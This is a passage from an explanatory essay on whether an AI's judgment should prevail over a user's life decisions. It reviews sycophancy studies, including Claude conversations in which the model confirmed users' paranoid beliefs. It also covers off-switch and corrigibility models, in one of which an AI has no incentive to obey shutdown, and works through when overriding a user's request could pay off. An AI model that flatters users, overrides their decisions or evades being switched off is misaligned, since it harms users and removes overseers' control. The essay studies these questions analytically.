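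The AI also needs less judgment in these trials than it would need to advise Ruth on whether to move. Women who answer an advertisement about distress want to feel less distressed, and the app can help them with breathing exercises without knowing better than they do what is good for them.

### Relief from anger and fear

In July 2026, news outlets reported that chatbots ease anger and fear better than people do. The research behind these reports measured only immediate reactions. Antipov (2026) explains in *Даже ваш лучший друг проигрывает ИИ* that 1,233 people in five experiments imagined everyday troubles, such as missing an expected promotion, and read comforting messages from ordinary people or from ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro. *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On* appears to be an earlier version of the research.

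The chatbots' messages left people calmer than human messages did when the situation involved anger or fear, but worked about as well as human messages for sadness. Adding or removing statements that the person's feelings were understandable made little difference. Concrete steps helped most, whether a person or a chatbot wrote them. A human writer might suggest a walk or a cup of tea, while a chatbot more often set out a plan in stages.

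Friends could use this finding when they write to someone who is upset. But the participants weren't really facing these troubles, so the experiments can't show whether the plans would have worked.

### The missing trial

No published trial seems to have tested whether people facing a major decision do better by following an AI's judgment or their own, and the closest precedent used a coin toss instead of an AI.

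*Heads or Tails* (2021), by the economist Steven Levitt, describes a website where people who couldn't make up their minds tossed a virtual coin. Visitors made more than 20,000 tosses on questions such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship. Heads meant making the change and tails meant leaving things as they were. Many people ignored the result, but those who got heads were considerably more likely to make the change. They were also happier six months later than those who got tails.

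Chance decided who got heads, so the difference is evidence that the change itself made people happier. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the participants were volunteers and many did not answer the later surveys. It also applies only to people who were undecided enough to toss a coin. But it suggests that such people are too reluctant to change, and that a rule of making the change whenever they are torn would improve on their own judgment. Researchers have found that several chatbots prefer the status quo, and an AI with that preference might do worse than the coin.

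The missing trial would put an AI's recommendation in place of the coin:

1. Before getting any advice, each person records their two options, which one they lean towards, what they hope to achieve, and how satisfied with life they expect to be under each option.
2. The AI interviews them, then records its own choice and the same two predictions without showing them to the person.
3. If the AI and the person agree, the person goes ahead. If they differ, a random draw decides whether the researchers ask the person to follow their own inclination or the AI's recommendation.
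4. For a year, participants report their mood at random moments and their satisfaction with life every month. At the end, they report how far they have achieved the aims they wrote down at the start.
5. The researchers compare the two groups as the draw formed them, including people who did the opposite of what the draw called for.

If Ruth leans towards staying and the AI recommends going, the researchers would choose one of the two at random and ask her to do it. They would score the result by the aims she started with, so that the AI couldn't get a better score by changing her values.

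The fifth step is necessary because people who ignore the draw probably differ from those who follow it, but it makes any effect harder to detect:

difference between the groups = c × e

Here e is the effect of taking the AI's option, and c is how much more often people take it when the researchers ask them to. Suppose the AI's option is worth 0.4 points of life satisfaction on a ten-point scale. If 70% of the AI group take it, but so do 20% of the other group, c is 0.5 and the groups will differ by only 0.2 points. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is:

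n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation)² / (difference)² = 16 × 2² / 0.2² = 1,600

If people disagreed with the AI in a quarter of cases, the researchers would have to recruit 12,800 people to get two groups of 1,600 who disagreed with it. If everyone complied, 400 in each group would be enough.

Even if the AI clearly wins, the researchers should check why. If change is usually good for undecided people, an AI that often recommends change will win without understanding individuals. The researchers should therefore look separately at people who leaned towards staying when the AI recommended leaving, and at people who leaned towards leaving when it recommended staying. An AI that can tell which choice suits which person should win in both groups, while one that only benefits from the general rule would win in the first and lose in the second.

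These trials face serious ethical obstacles. Ethics committees usually allow researchers to assign a treatment by chance only when it is uncertain which option is better, so close decisions like Ruth's are easier to study. But a sovereign AI would make the most difference when the user is sure and the AI is equally sure of the opposite, and few people who are sure would let a random draw overrule them. Some choices, such as having a child, are too hard to reverse to be assigned by chance. Spouses, children and other relatives, such as Ruth's father, would also live with the result, and they may not have agreed to take part.

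Participants would have to be free to ignore the draw, as Levitt's were. The trial would therefore test advice that people choose to follow, and they might react differently to an AI that acted against their wishes.

Such a trial would also have practical problems. Participants would know whose choice they were following, which could affect how they judged the outcome. Those whose decisions turned out badly might stop answering the surveys. Developers would probably replace the AI before the year was over. A year is also too short to judge some decisions. In Ruth's invented scores, staying looked better after six months and going looked better after three years.

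A cheaper first step would be to repeat the British trial, but add a group that talks to nobody, ask everyone beforehand what they plan to do, and survey them again a year later.

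## When people approve of advice that serves them badly

Until someone runs that trial, the usual evidence that an AI gives good advice is that people like it. Research on sycophancy suggests that people sometimes prefer advice that serves them badly, which would make their approval less reliable as evidence.

### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often 11 language models approved of something a user had done or planned to do. They calculated an endorsement rate for each model:

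endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies)

| Messages | Number | People's rate | Models' average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 87% |
| Reddit posts whose author the top comment blamed | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | No human comparison | 47% |

The study's main figure is that AI approved 49% more often than people. This appears to be the average of the three gaps in percentage points, with the human rate for harmful acts counted as zero. On general requests for advice, the models approved more than twice as often as people. But the approval rate leaves out replies that took no clear side, so for a typical model it covers only 885 of the 3,027 requests.

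The human rate in the second row is zero because of how the researchers chose the posts. On this Reddit forum, users comment on whether a post's author was in the wrong and vote on each other's comments. In the preprint, released under the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they treated the top comment as the human verdict and kept only posts where it blamed the author.

Using the top comment as the human baseline can exaggerate the gap between models and people. Suppose 60 out of 100 readers blame the person who wrote a post. The top comment will probably blame that person too, so the post counts as one that no human approves of. A model that approved 40% of the time would match the readers exactly and still look 40 points too agreeable. The researchers also made the models answer these posts with only the forum's abbreviation for guilty or not guilty, although Huang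 found that models' verdicts are more reliable when they answer in their own words. Cheng and colleagues got a similar result when they used judgments by paid online workers as the baseline, so the top comments are less likely to explain the whole gap.

When the models replied at length, their approval was often indirect. In an example from Stanford (2026), a user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, and asked whether this was wrong. The model replied that the deception seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". A user could easily mistake this for a neutral assessment.

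### What one exchange changed

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either took their side or blamed them. The first also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants talked with an AI for eight turns about a real conflict from their past.

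The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales if the reply or the AI took their side.

| | Imagined conflict, style varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, author varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
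| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The measure of willingness to repair the conflict combined three questions about apologising, doing something to make things better, and changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote a message to the other person. When the AI's reply had taken their side, half apologised or admitted fault in the message, compared with 75% when it had blamed them.

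A warm tone made no clear difference to people's judgments of the conflict. Telling them the adviser was a human or an AI made no clear difference either, although they trusted the adviser more when told it was human. The adviser's agreement had a larger effect on people who thought it was objective. In the live chats, the agreeable AI was much less likely to encourage users to consider the other person's point of view, and did so in fewer than 10% of its replies.

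These experiments are good evidence that one exchange can change how people see a conflict, but they don't compare a sycophantic AI with a fair one. In the live chats, the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. The first version could have made people too sure of themselves, the second could have made them doubt themselves unfairly, or both could have contributed to the gap of 1.03 points. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

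The comparison also suggests that the preference for agreement is rather mild. People rated an AI that had blamed them for eight turns only about half a point lower in quality than one that had taken their side.

### Whether an apology is the right outcome

Cheng and colleagues treat less willingness to apologise as a harm. That is reasonable if the user was in the wrong, but someone who apologises to a manipulative partner may be worse off for it. In the imagined conflicts, the only evidence that the user was in the wrong is that a top Reddit comment blamed the person who posted. In the live chats there is no such evidence, because the researchers chose ambiguous conflicts and heard only one side.

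What people owe others is also different from what is good for them. If Ruth quarrels with her brother about who should look after their father, she may owe him an apology even if it does her no good. Most people want to keep their close relationships, so refusing to make up will often harm them too, but Cheng and colleagues didn't follow participants to see whether it did.

In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University agreed that training a model to satisfy users may bias it towards agreement, but questioned the human responses used for comparison. Meng argued that popular online comments and expert replies may not reflect how people treat each other in real life, where they also flatter each other, according to *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026). Meng also warned that a less agreeable AI might seem less empathetic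 and be less pleasant to use.

In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues say that the right baseline depends on the AI's role, and that one AI may be adviser, neutral outsider, editor and assistant to the same user. They defend using strangers with no stake in the conflict as the baseline because people often expect an AI to be neutral. They accept that nobody knows whether friends and relatives would agree more or less than strangers do.

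Meng's objection weakens the claim that AI flatters people more than their friends do. But if Ruth's friends also tell her what she wants to hear, she needs an adviser who won't even more. She can allow for her friends' bias because she knows they are on her side. In the live chats, by contrast, participants called the agreeable AI "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the AI that blamed them.

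### How ratings strengthen agreement

Developers don't need to want a flattering model to end up with one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed how this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method of training a model on people's ratings. The process has four steps:

1. Raters compare two replies to a user who is mistaken. They choose the reply that agrees with the user slightly more often, perhaps because it seems kinder or because they share the mistake.
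2. The preference model learns from these choices to give agreeing replies higher scores.
3. Training makes high-scoring replies more common, so the language model agrees more often.
4. When raters with the same tastes compare the new model with the old one, they prefer the new one.

If every agreeing reply gets one score and every correcting reply gets another, the mathematics reduces to:

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (p / (1 − p))ᵏ

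Here p is how often raters prefer the reply that agrees with the user, and k is how strongly training pushes the model towards high scores. Suppose a model initially agrees with a mistaken user 40% of the time, or odds of 2 to 3. If raters prefer agreement 60% of the time and k is 3, training multiplies those odds by 1.5³, or about 3.4, so the model then agrees 69% of the time.

The new model will look like an improvement in the next round of ratings. Raters favour agreement 10 percentage points more often than chance, and the new model agrees 29 points more often, so they should prefer it in about 50 + 0.10 × 29 ≈ 53% of comparisons. A developer who looked only at ratings would release the new model.

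Training on ratings can also have the opposite effect. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they had publicly available preference models score 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When they generated several replies and kept the one with the highest score, agreement increased on those questions and decreased on the others. Raters therefore often reward a correction, at least when they can look up the answer, which they can't do for a question like whether Ruth or her brother is being unfair.

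Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but haven't tested, that sycophancy gets worse when people rate the answers to their own questions, because they believe any mistakes their questions contain. Chatbots collect ratings this way through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that the model was flattering them. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the company's tests had generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

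Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the invented example, a penalty equal to the gap between the two scores would keep agreement at 40%. They proved that this penalty prevents agreement from rising while changing the trained model as little as possible, but they have not tried it in practice. The method also requires a way to detect when the user is wrong, which is very hard when the question is about a family quarrel rather than a simple fact like the capital of France.

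### Records of real conversations

Records of ordinary use can show how often agreement has effects similar to those found in experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from a single week in December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three kinds of distortion. Anthropic's summary of the research illustrates these distortions with the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job.

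| Kind of distortion | What happens to the user | When deciding whether to quit | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Their beliefs become less accurate | Claude misleads them about which other jobs would suit them | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgment | They judge by values that aren't really theirs | They start to put pay and titles ahead of the creative work they care about | 1 in 2,100 |
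| Action | They act against their own values | They send a cover letter by Claude that leaves out their real motives | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates cover conversations that could lead to a distortion, whether or not one occurred. In severe cases of the first kind, users described elaborate plots against them and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". In the second kind, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" and said the user must leave. In the third, it wrote whole romantic exchanges for users, including instructions to wait three or four hours before replying.

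Severe cases were rare, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Sycophantic approval was the most common way Claude could distort someone's beliefs, and the most common subject was what another person was thinking or feeling. That fits the experiments, in which the AI also heard only one person's side.

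Claude's ratings are rough. They were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels. A high rating also doesn't mean Claude gave bad advice. If someone with a violent partner asks what to do and Claude tells them to leave, the advice may be excellent but could still be rated a risk because the user has handed over a value judgment.

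### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and this was true of all three kinds of distortion.

But users rated conversations well below average when they seemed to have acted on the advice. This is unsurprising, because the researchers often identified these conversations by the user's regret. The users who regretted sending messages written by Claude had sent them to romantic partners or relatives, and some of these messages had led to arguments, rejection or being blocked.

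People who had come to believe something false still rated their conversations above average, even though some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. Most of these people expressed no regret. This is the clearest evidence against relying on approval, because they were probably worse off and didn't know it.

In the main sample, Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and signs of a distorted action in about 1 in 5,600. They found no confirmed case in which a user had made a judgment by values that weren't their own. Their method could hardly have found one unless the user noticed the change and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone who has gradually come to care more about status than creative work may think they have grown up. The method did flag some such cases in the separate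 sample of rated conversations, and users rated those conversations poorly.

Sharma and colleagues also checked whether Anthropic's training would reward such replies. They wrote 360 test conversations designed to elicit them, generated 32 replies to each, and scored the replies with one of the company's preference models. Choosing the highest-scoring replies made little difference to how often Claude took over the user's judgment. A preference model trained to reward honesty as well as helpfulness therefore seems to avoid the worst effects of relying on users' approval alone, but it didn't discourage the behaviour.

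### What the transcripts leave out

A transcript doesn't record what happens after the conversation ends. If Claude helps someone write to an estranged brother, the user may not return to report whether the two made up or never spoke again. Sharma and colleagues think they have undercounted harm, because many people won't notice it or won't tell Claude. They must have missed many good outcomes too, so the transcripts can't show whether the advice did more good than harm overall.

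Transcripts also can't show what would have happened without the AI. A user who sent a hurtful message written by Claude might otherwise have written a worse one, or asked a friend who would have told them to wait until morning. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned that they had also looked for support from other sources, such as family, professionals or websites. The company acknowledges that it can't tell from the transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

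Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Newer models may have contributed, but more vulnerable people may also have started using Claude, or users may have become more willing to discuss private matters. Anthropic reports that sycophancy fell from one generation of Claude to the next, so the rise may be due more to how people used Claude than to how readily it agreed with them.

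### Whether newer models flatter less

The models that Cheng and colleagues tested in 2025 are now old. Anthropic's study of guidance used a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, people asked what to do in their own lives. An automated grader checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

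The 9% can't be compared with the 49% that Cheng and colleagues reported, because the grader looked for excessive agreement in whole conversations and had no human baseline. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and in 9% of the others, and users pushed back most often about relationships. A user who keeps arguing for resigning tomorrow may eventually get Claude to agree without giving it a better reason.

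Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations in which users pushed back or gave a lot of one-sided detail. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution. To test the result, the researchers had newer models continue real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other areas.

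In one of these conversations, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

This is good evidence that a developer can reduce sycophancy, since the test started from conversations that had already gone wrong. It is weaker evidence that the new training caused the improvement, because Anthropic changed many other things between the two models and doesn't claim a causal link. The grader was also a Claude model, so it may have missed forms of flattery that Claude models share. Anthropic has since released newer models, whose rates of sycophancy may differ.

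### Approval and the person's good

Approval is still some evidence that advice is good. Raters often prefer a correction to a comforting mistake, and people who regret taking advice tend to give it a thumbs-down. But approval is least reliable when the user is mistaken, which is also when better judgment would be most useful. A wise AI and a flattering one will both agree with a user who is right about her decision, but when she is wrong, the wise one has to disagree and risk a lower rating. A high rating is therefore poor evidence that an AI judges what is good for her better than she does, because an AI that repeated her own opinion could earn it too.

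An AI that tells people what they approve of also isn't acting on a judgment of what is good for them. If Ruth and her brother each describe their quarrel to it and it tells both of them that they are right, its answer depends on who is asking. It may have a better judgment that it doesn't express, as in the donation experiment, where ChatGPT suggested much smaller donations to users than it chose itself. Sycophancy in today's models means that their advice may not reflect what they would otherwise conclude, but it doesn't show that an AI couldn't judge well what is good for someone.

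Making a model less agreeable won't necessarily give it better judgment. The version of GPT-4o that blamed every user was not sycophantic at all, and it must have been wrong about many of them. Researchers should measure how often a model disagrees with people who turn out to be wrong and, separately, with people who turn out to be right. A model with good judgment would disagree often with the first group and rarely with the second, while a model that had only learned to argue would disagree often with both.

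## When overriding a request would leave the person better off

Even if an AI's choices turned out better for people, on average, than their own, that wouldn't settle whose choice should prevail when the AI and the user disagree. The average also includes decisions on which they agree, where there is nothing to override.

### Accuracy in disagreements

Take 100 decisions with two options each, one of which is better for the user. The numbers are invented.

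| | User picks the better option | User picks the worse option |
|---|---|---|
| AI picks the better option | 60 | 20 |
| AI picks the worse option | 10 | 10 |

Out of 100 decisions, the AI is right in 80 and the user in 70. They disagree in 30, and the AI is right in 20 of those, or only two thirds.

If all mistakes are equally bad, overriding the user in every disagreement is better than always obeying, because it leads to 10 mistakes instead of 20. But wrongly overriding may be worse than wrongly obeying. A user who regrets resigning made the mistake themselves and can look for another job, whereas a user whose AI wrongly blocks the resignation letter loses both the better option and control of a decision about their own life. If a wrongful override is three times as bad, always obeying is better, because its total harm is 20, compared with 10 × 3 = 30 for always overriding.

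In general, let q be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, and let k be the cost of a wrongful override relative to a wrongful act of obedience. Overriding does better only if:

q > k / (k + 1)

If a wrongful override does three times as much harm as a correct one prevents (k = 3), the AI has to be right in more than 75% of disagreements. The same condition applies to an expert who overrules a formula, except that here the two kinds of error can do unequal harm. The ratio k can also be below 1, as when a user is about to send their savings to a swindler and a wrongful block would waste only an hour of their time. The AI then doesn't need to be right very often.

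Overall accuracy doesn't determine q. If an AI is right in 80 of 100 decisions and a user is right in 70, q can be anywhere from 60% to 100%. It is 100% if the user is wrong whenever the AI is, because the user is then never right alone. It is 60% if they are never wrong together, because the AI is then right alone in 30 decisions and the user in 20. A study that reports only the two averages doesn't show where q falls in that range.

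The AI could also override only when it is very confident. Suppose that is true in 12 of the 30 disagreements, and it is right in 11 of them. The loss is then 3 for the one mistake plus 9 for the cases in which it was right but obeyed. The total of 12 is lower than if it always obeyed or always overrode. But this works only if the AI's confidence is reliable when a user disagrees with it.

### Learning from imperfect orders

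The model in *Should Robots be Obedient?* describes how an AI could learn to recognise a person's mistakes. Milli and colleagues assume that each option has features, such as pay and free time, and that the person gives each feature a weight:

value = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + …

The robot has to infer these weights from the human's orders. The chance that the human orders an option is proportional to exp(value / β), where a higher β means the human makes more mistakes. If waiting for another job is worth 5 and quitting tomorrow is worth 2, a human with a β of 1 orders the better option 95% of the time, and one with a β of 10 does so 57% of the time.

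One order is weak evidence of what someone values, but random errors tend to cancel out over many orders. In simulations with ten options and ten features, the robot came to do better than an obedient one as it learned how much the human valued each feature. It also obeyed less and less, until it followed only the orders that were best for the human. When humans made more errors, the robot took longer to learn from their orders but eventually gained a larger advantage over the obedient robot.

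Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people's errors aren't purely random. Someone who keeps turning down new jobs because they overestimate how much they would miss the old one will look, in this model, like someone who values stability. Even choices made without error can be ambiguous. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves, for a similar model, that if an action is best under either of two goals, an AI that sees it may never become certain which goal the person has. For example, a user who works late every night may love the job or need the money.

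Obedience does better when the robot's model leaves out something the human values. Milli and colleagues propose a test for this, in which the robot obeys for a trial period and checks how often its model can explain an order. If the model fails too often, the robot goes on obeying. Suppose an AI's model of a user's job preferences includes only pay and how interesting the work is. The user can apply for a job that is low on both, average on both or high on both, and chooses the average one. No weighting of the two makes that job the single best choice, so the model must be missing something, perhaps that the job is near the user's sister. In the simulations, the test helped robots whose models were missing features and did no harm to the others.

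Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a faulty model can pass the test. For example, an AI might treat phoning Ruth's father and texting him as the same action. It would pass by predicting perfectly that she will contact him, then text him when she would have phoned.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask in *The Off-Switch Game* when an AI that is trying to benefit a human would let the human stop it. The AI can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the human to either approve it or switch the AI off. The AI doesn't know how much the plan is worth to the human, and switching off is worth 0.

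*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An AI assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for a user. It estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to the user, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks, there is a 60% chance that the user likes the hotel and approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise the user refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

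Neth then supposes that the user sometimes gives the wrong answer. Let ε be the chance of that, L the chance that the booking is bad multiplied by its average harm, and G the chance that it is good multiplied by its average benefit. If the AI would otherwise book at once, asking is better when:

(1 − ε) × L > ε × G

In the example, L is 0.4 × 20 = 8 and G is 18, so asking is better if the user's answer is wrong less than about 31% of the time (8 / 26). If the AI is more confident, the user's answer must be wrong far less often for asking to be better.

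| Possible value of the booking | Book at once | Ask a user who is never wrong | Highest error rate at which asking is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking is never worse if the human always answers correctly, and is strictly better if the AI thinks the plan could be either good or bad. For a fallible human, they assume that the AI's uncertainty follows a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². The AI should then defer if:

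σ² × s > |μ| × c

Here s is how sharply the human's chance of approving rises with the plan's true value, and c is the chance that the human overrules the AI's best guess. An AI should therefore defer more when it is unsure and the human is a good judge. The paper's example of a poor judge is a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Designers can't solve the problem by making an AI as uncertain as possible, because it would then be much less useful.

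Neth objects that once users can give misleading answers, whether the AI defers depends on its initial beliefs about their values. Those beliefs may be as hard to specify as the values themselves, and the game was supposed to make an AI safe even if its designers couldn't specify what people value.

Carey objects that the AI's whole picture of human values may be wrong. In one example, a programming error in 10% of cases makes the AI treat a harm as a benefit. In half of those cases, the human loses 50 from the AI's plan, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so they lose on average. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty AI has no incentive to obey it. If the designers instead add a fixed rule that the AI must shut down when told to, the human can gain 0.9 on average. Even this rule can fail if the AI finds a way to avoid receiving the instruction.

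A contributor to the forum post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* responded to this kind of criticism by arguing that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. They added that an assistant that always asked permission would be undesirable, and that it should ask only when it is uncertain. That seems right for minor actions such as rinsing a plate, one of the post's examples. But Carey's objection is stronger when an AI is about to overrule someone, because an AI with a wrong model of that person may be very confident. A fixed rule that the user can always stop the AI would protect the user without requiring the AI to ask permission for every minor action.

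### Why good advice may not carry over to action

Even if an AI's estimates are right on average, its estimates for the options it chooses will tend to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) explains that choosing the option with the highest estimated value favours overestimated options. Suppose several options are equally good, and the errors in their estimates are independent and follow a bell curve. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces results showing that the highest estimate is then too high, on average, by 0.56 standard deviations of those errors with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten.

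The option with the highest estimate can be the best one even if that estimate is too high. Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) covers three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. Choosing the option with the highest estimate picks the best one 73% of the time, but the chosen option's estimate is too high by an average of 0.54 standard deviations.

Studies of advice and prediction usually average over every case. An AI that overrode people would act only where it estimated a large gain, and those cases would include a disproportionate share of its overestimates. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. If the AI's choice is on average no better than the user's, and both true gains and errors follow bell curves, the adjustment is:

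expected gain = λ × estimated gain

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) calls λ the reliability, the share of the variation in the estimates that reflects real differences. If an AI estimates that overriding Ruth's request would raise her life satisfaction by 3 points and λ is 0.4, the expected gain is only 1.2 points, which might not justify overriding her. Ben-Haim points out that the difficulty is knowing what to expect beforehand.

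An AI's own predictions can't show whether its choices worked. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities, and set it up so that no method could produce more employment than random assignment. A predictive model used to evaluate the chosen assignments still showed gains of about 60%. The real programmes may work, and one team has since established gains by a method that doesn't rely on such predictions. But an AI that used its own predictions to report how much its overrides had helped people could be equally misleading.

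The other difficulty is that one model's mistake can affect everyone who follows it. Suppose a million people face the same kind of decision, and each has an independent 30% chance of judging it wrongly. Very close to 300,000 will get it wrong. If they all follow one model that gives everyone the same answer and gets 20% of such kinds of decision wrong, the expected number falls to 200,000, but the actual number will be either zero or a million. The contrast is smaller in practice, because people share some errors, such as the impact bias, and a model can tailor its answers.

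A developer can fix a shared error for everyone at once, but only after noticing it. If an AI stopped all million people from taking a better option, none of them could show that it was better. If the AI only advised against the option, some people would take it anyway and provide that evidence.

Consulting a second AI may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make similar mistakes. Bommasani (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, found that when systems share training data, the same people are more likely to get bad results from all of them. Models should agree on easy questions, and Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that how much agreement is too much depends on how much one would expect from independent models. But if three chatbots all advise Ruth to stay, that is weaker evidence than the same advice from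 three independent advisers.

### Options between obeying and overriding

An AI with good judgment can also use it while leaving the decision to the user, most simply by giving a warning. Suppose that, in the 30 disagreements above, a warning changes the user's mind in 12 of the 20 cases where the AI is right. The warning's value still depends on how often it also changes the user's mind when the user was right.

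| Policy | Better option missed because the user kept their own choice | Better option lost because the AI's choice prevailed | Cost if all mistakes are equal | Cost if wrongly losing one's own choice counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always obey | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Always override | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Override only when very confident | 9 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| Warn a user who can often tell when the AI is wrong | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
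| Warn a user who can't tell | 8 | 6 | 14 | 26 |

Warning a user who can't tell good warnings from bad ones could be worse than just obeying. The last column probably understates the value of warnings, though, because a user who changes their mind after a warning still makes the decision.

A warning works best when the AI knows something the user doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) give the example of an AI with file-deletion code that works on only one of two versions of the user's operating system. The AI knows which version the code works on, and the user knows which version is installed. If the AI can't share what it knows, always waiting for approval has an average payoff of 1, while sometimes running the code without asking has an average payoff of 1.75. If it can tell the user which version the code works on, the user will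 run the code only when it works, and the average payoff rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that when an AI can pass on everything it has observed, a rational human can make the decision alone. Real users may not take in everything the AI tells them, especially if they are upset.

Asking is better when the user has the missing fact, such as that their visa depends on their job. But a question is useful only if some answer would change what the AI does. In Neth's example, if the user's answer is wrong 2% of the time and the AI is free to ignore it, the very confident AI books the hotel whatever the user says. Questions also take up the user's attention, so an AI should save them for decisions that matter.

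An AI could also delay acting on a request. If a user writes a resignation letter at midnight after a terrible day, the AI could suggest sending it in the morning. Waiting does little harm if the office is closed, but the user could lose another job if that employer's offer expires overnight. The user should be able to cancel the delay, because otherwise the AI is temporarily overriding their decision.

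Finally, users can give the AI standing instructions. A user might write in a calm moment, "Don't let me resign on the day of an argument. Make me wait until the next morning." An AI that then held back the resignation letter would be acting on the user's own decision. Mentioning a goal, such as saving for a home, doesn't authorise the AI to block a resignation. Even an explicit instruction may be out of date or may not fit the case, for example if the argument was about the employer's refusal to fix a dangerous machine. So the instruction should include a way for the user to cancel it.

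### Which inputs researchers have measured

Applying this reasoning to real decisions requires numbers that mostly don't exist.

| Input | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| How often people choose the option that is better for them | Researchers have tested many forecasts of feelings, but seldom whether people rank their own options correctly |
| How often an AI would choose it | Researchers have tested predictions of people's answers and current satisfaction, but not of which choice would be better |
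| How often the AI is right when they disagree | Not measured for major personal decisions |
| Whether the AI's confidence is reliable in those cases | Not measured for major personal decisions |
| What the AI's model of a person leaves out | Not measured, and hard to detect |
| Whether people can tell good warnings from bad ones | Little evidence, but in the experiments by Landes and colleagues, good reasons persuaded people no more than no reasons |
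| How much worse a wrongful override is | Partly a value judgment |

A trial that randomly followed either the AI's choice or the person's would measure how often the AI is right when they disagree, at least among people willing to take part. But people can reasonably disagree about how bad it is to wrongly override a request compared with wrongly obeying it. A developer could ask each user how likely the AI would have to be right before it could block a request. A user who answered 95% would be treating a wrongful override as 19 times as bad as wrongly obeying. The same user might accept 50% for a suspicious bank transfer and refuse to name any number for a decision about their marriage.
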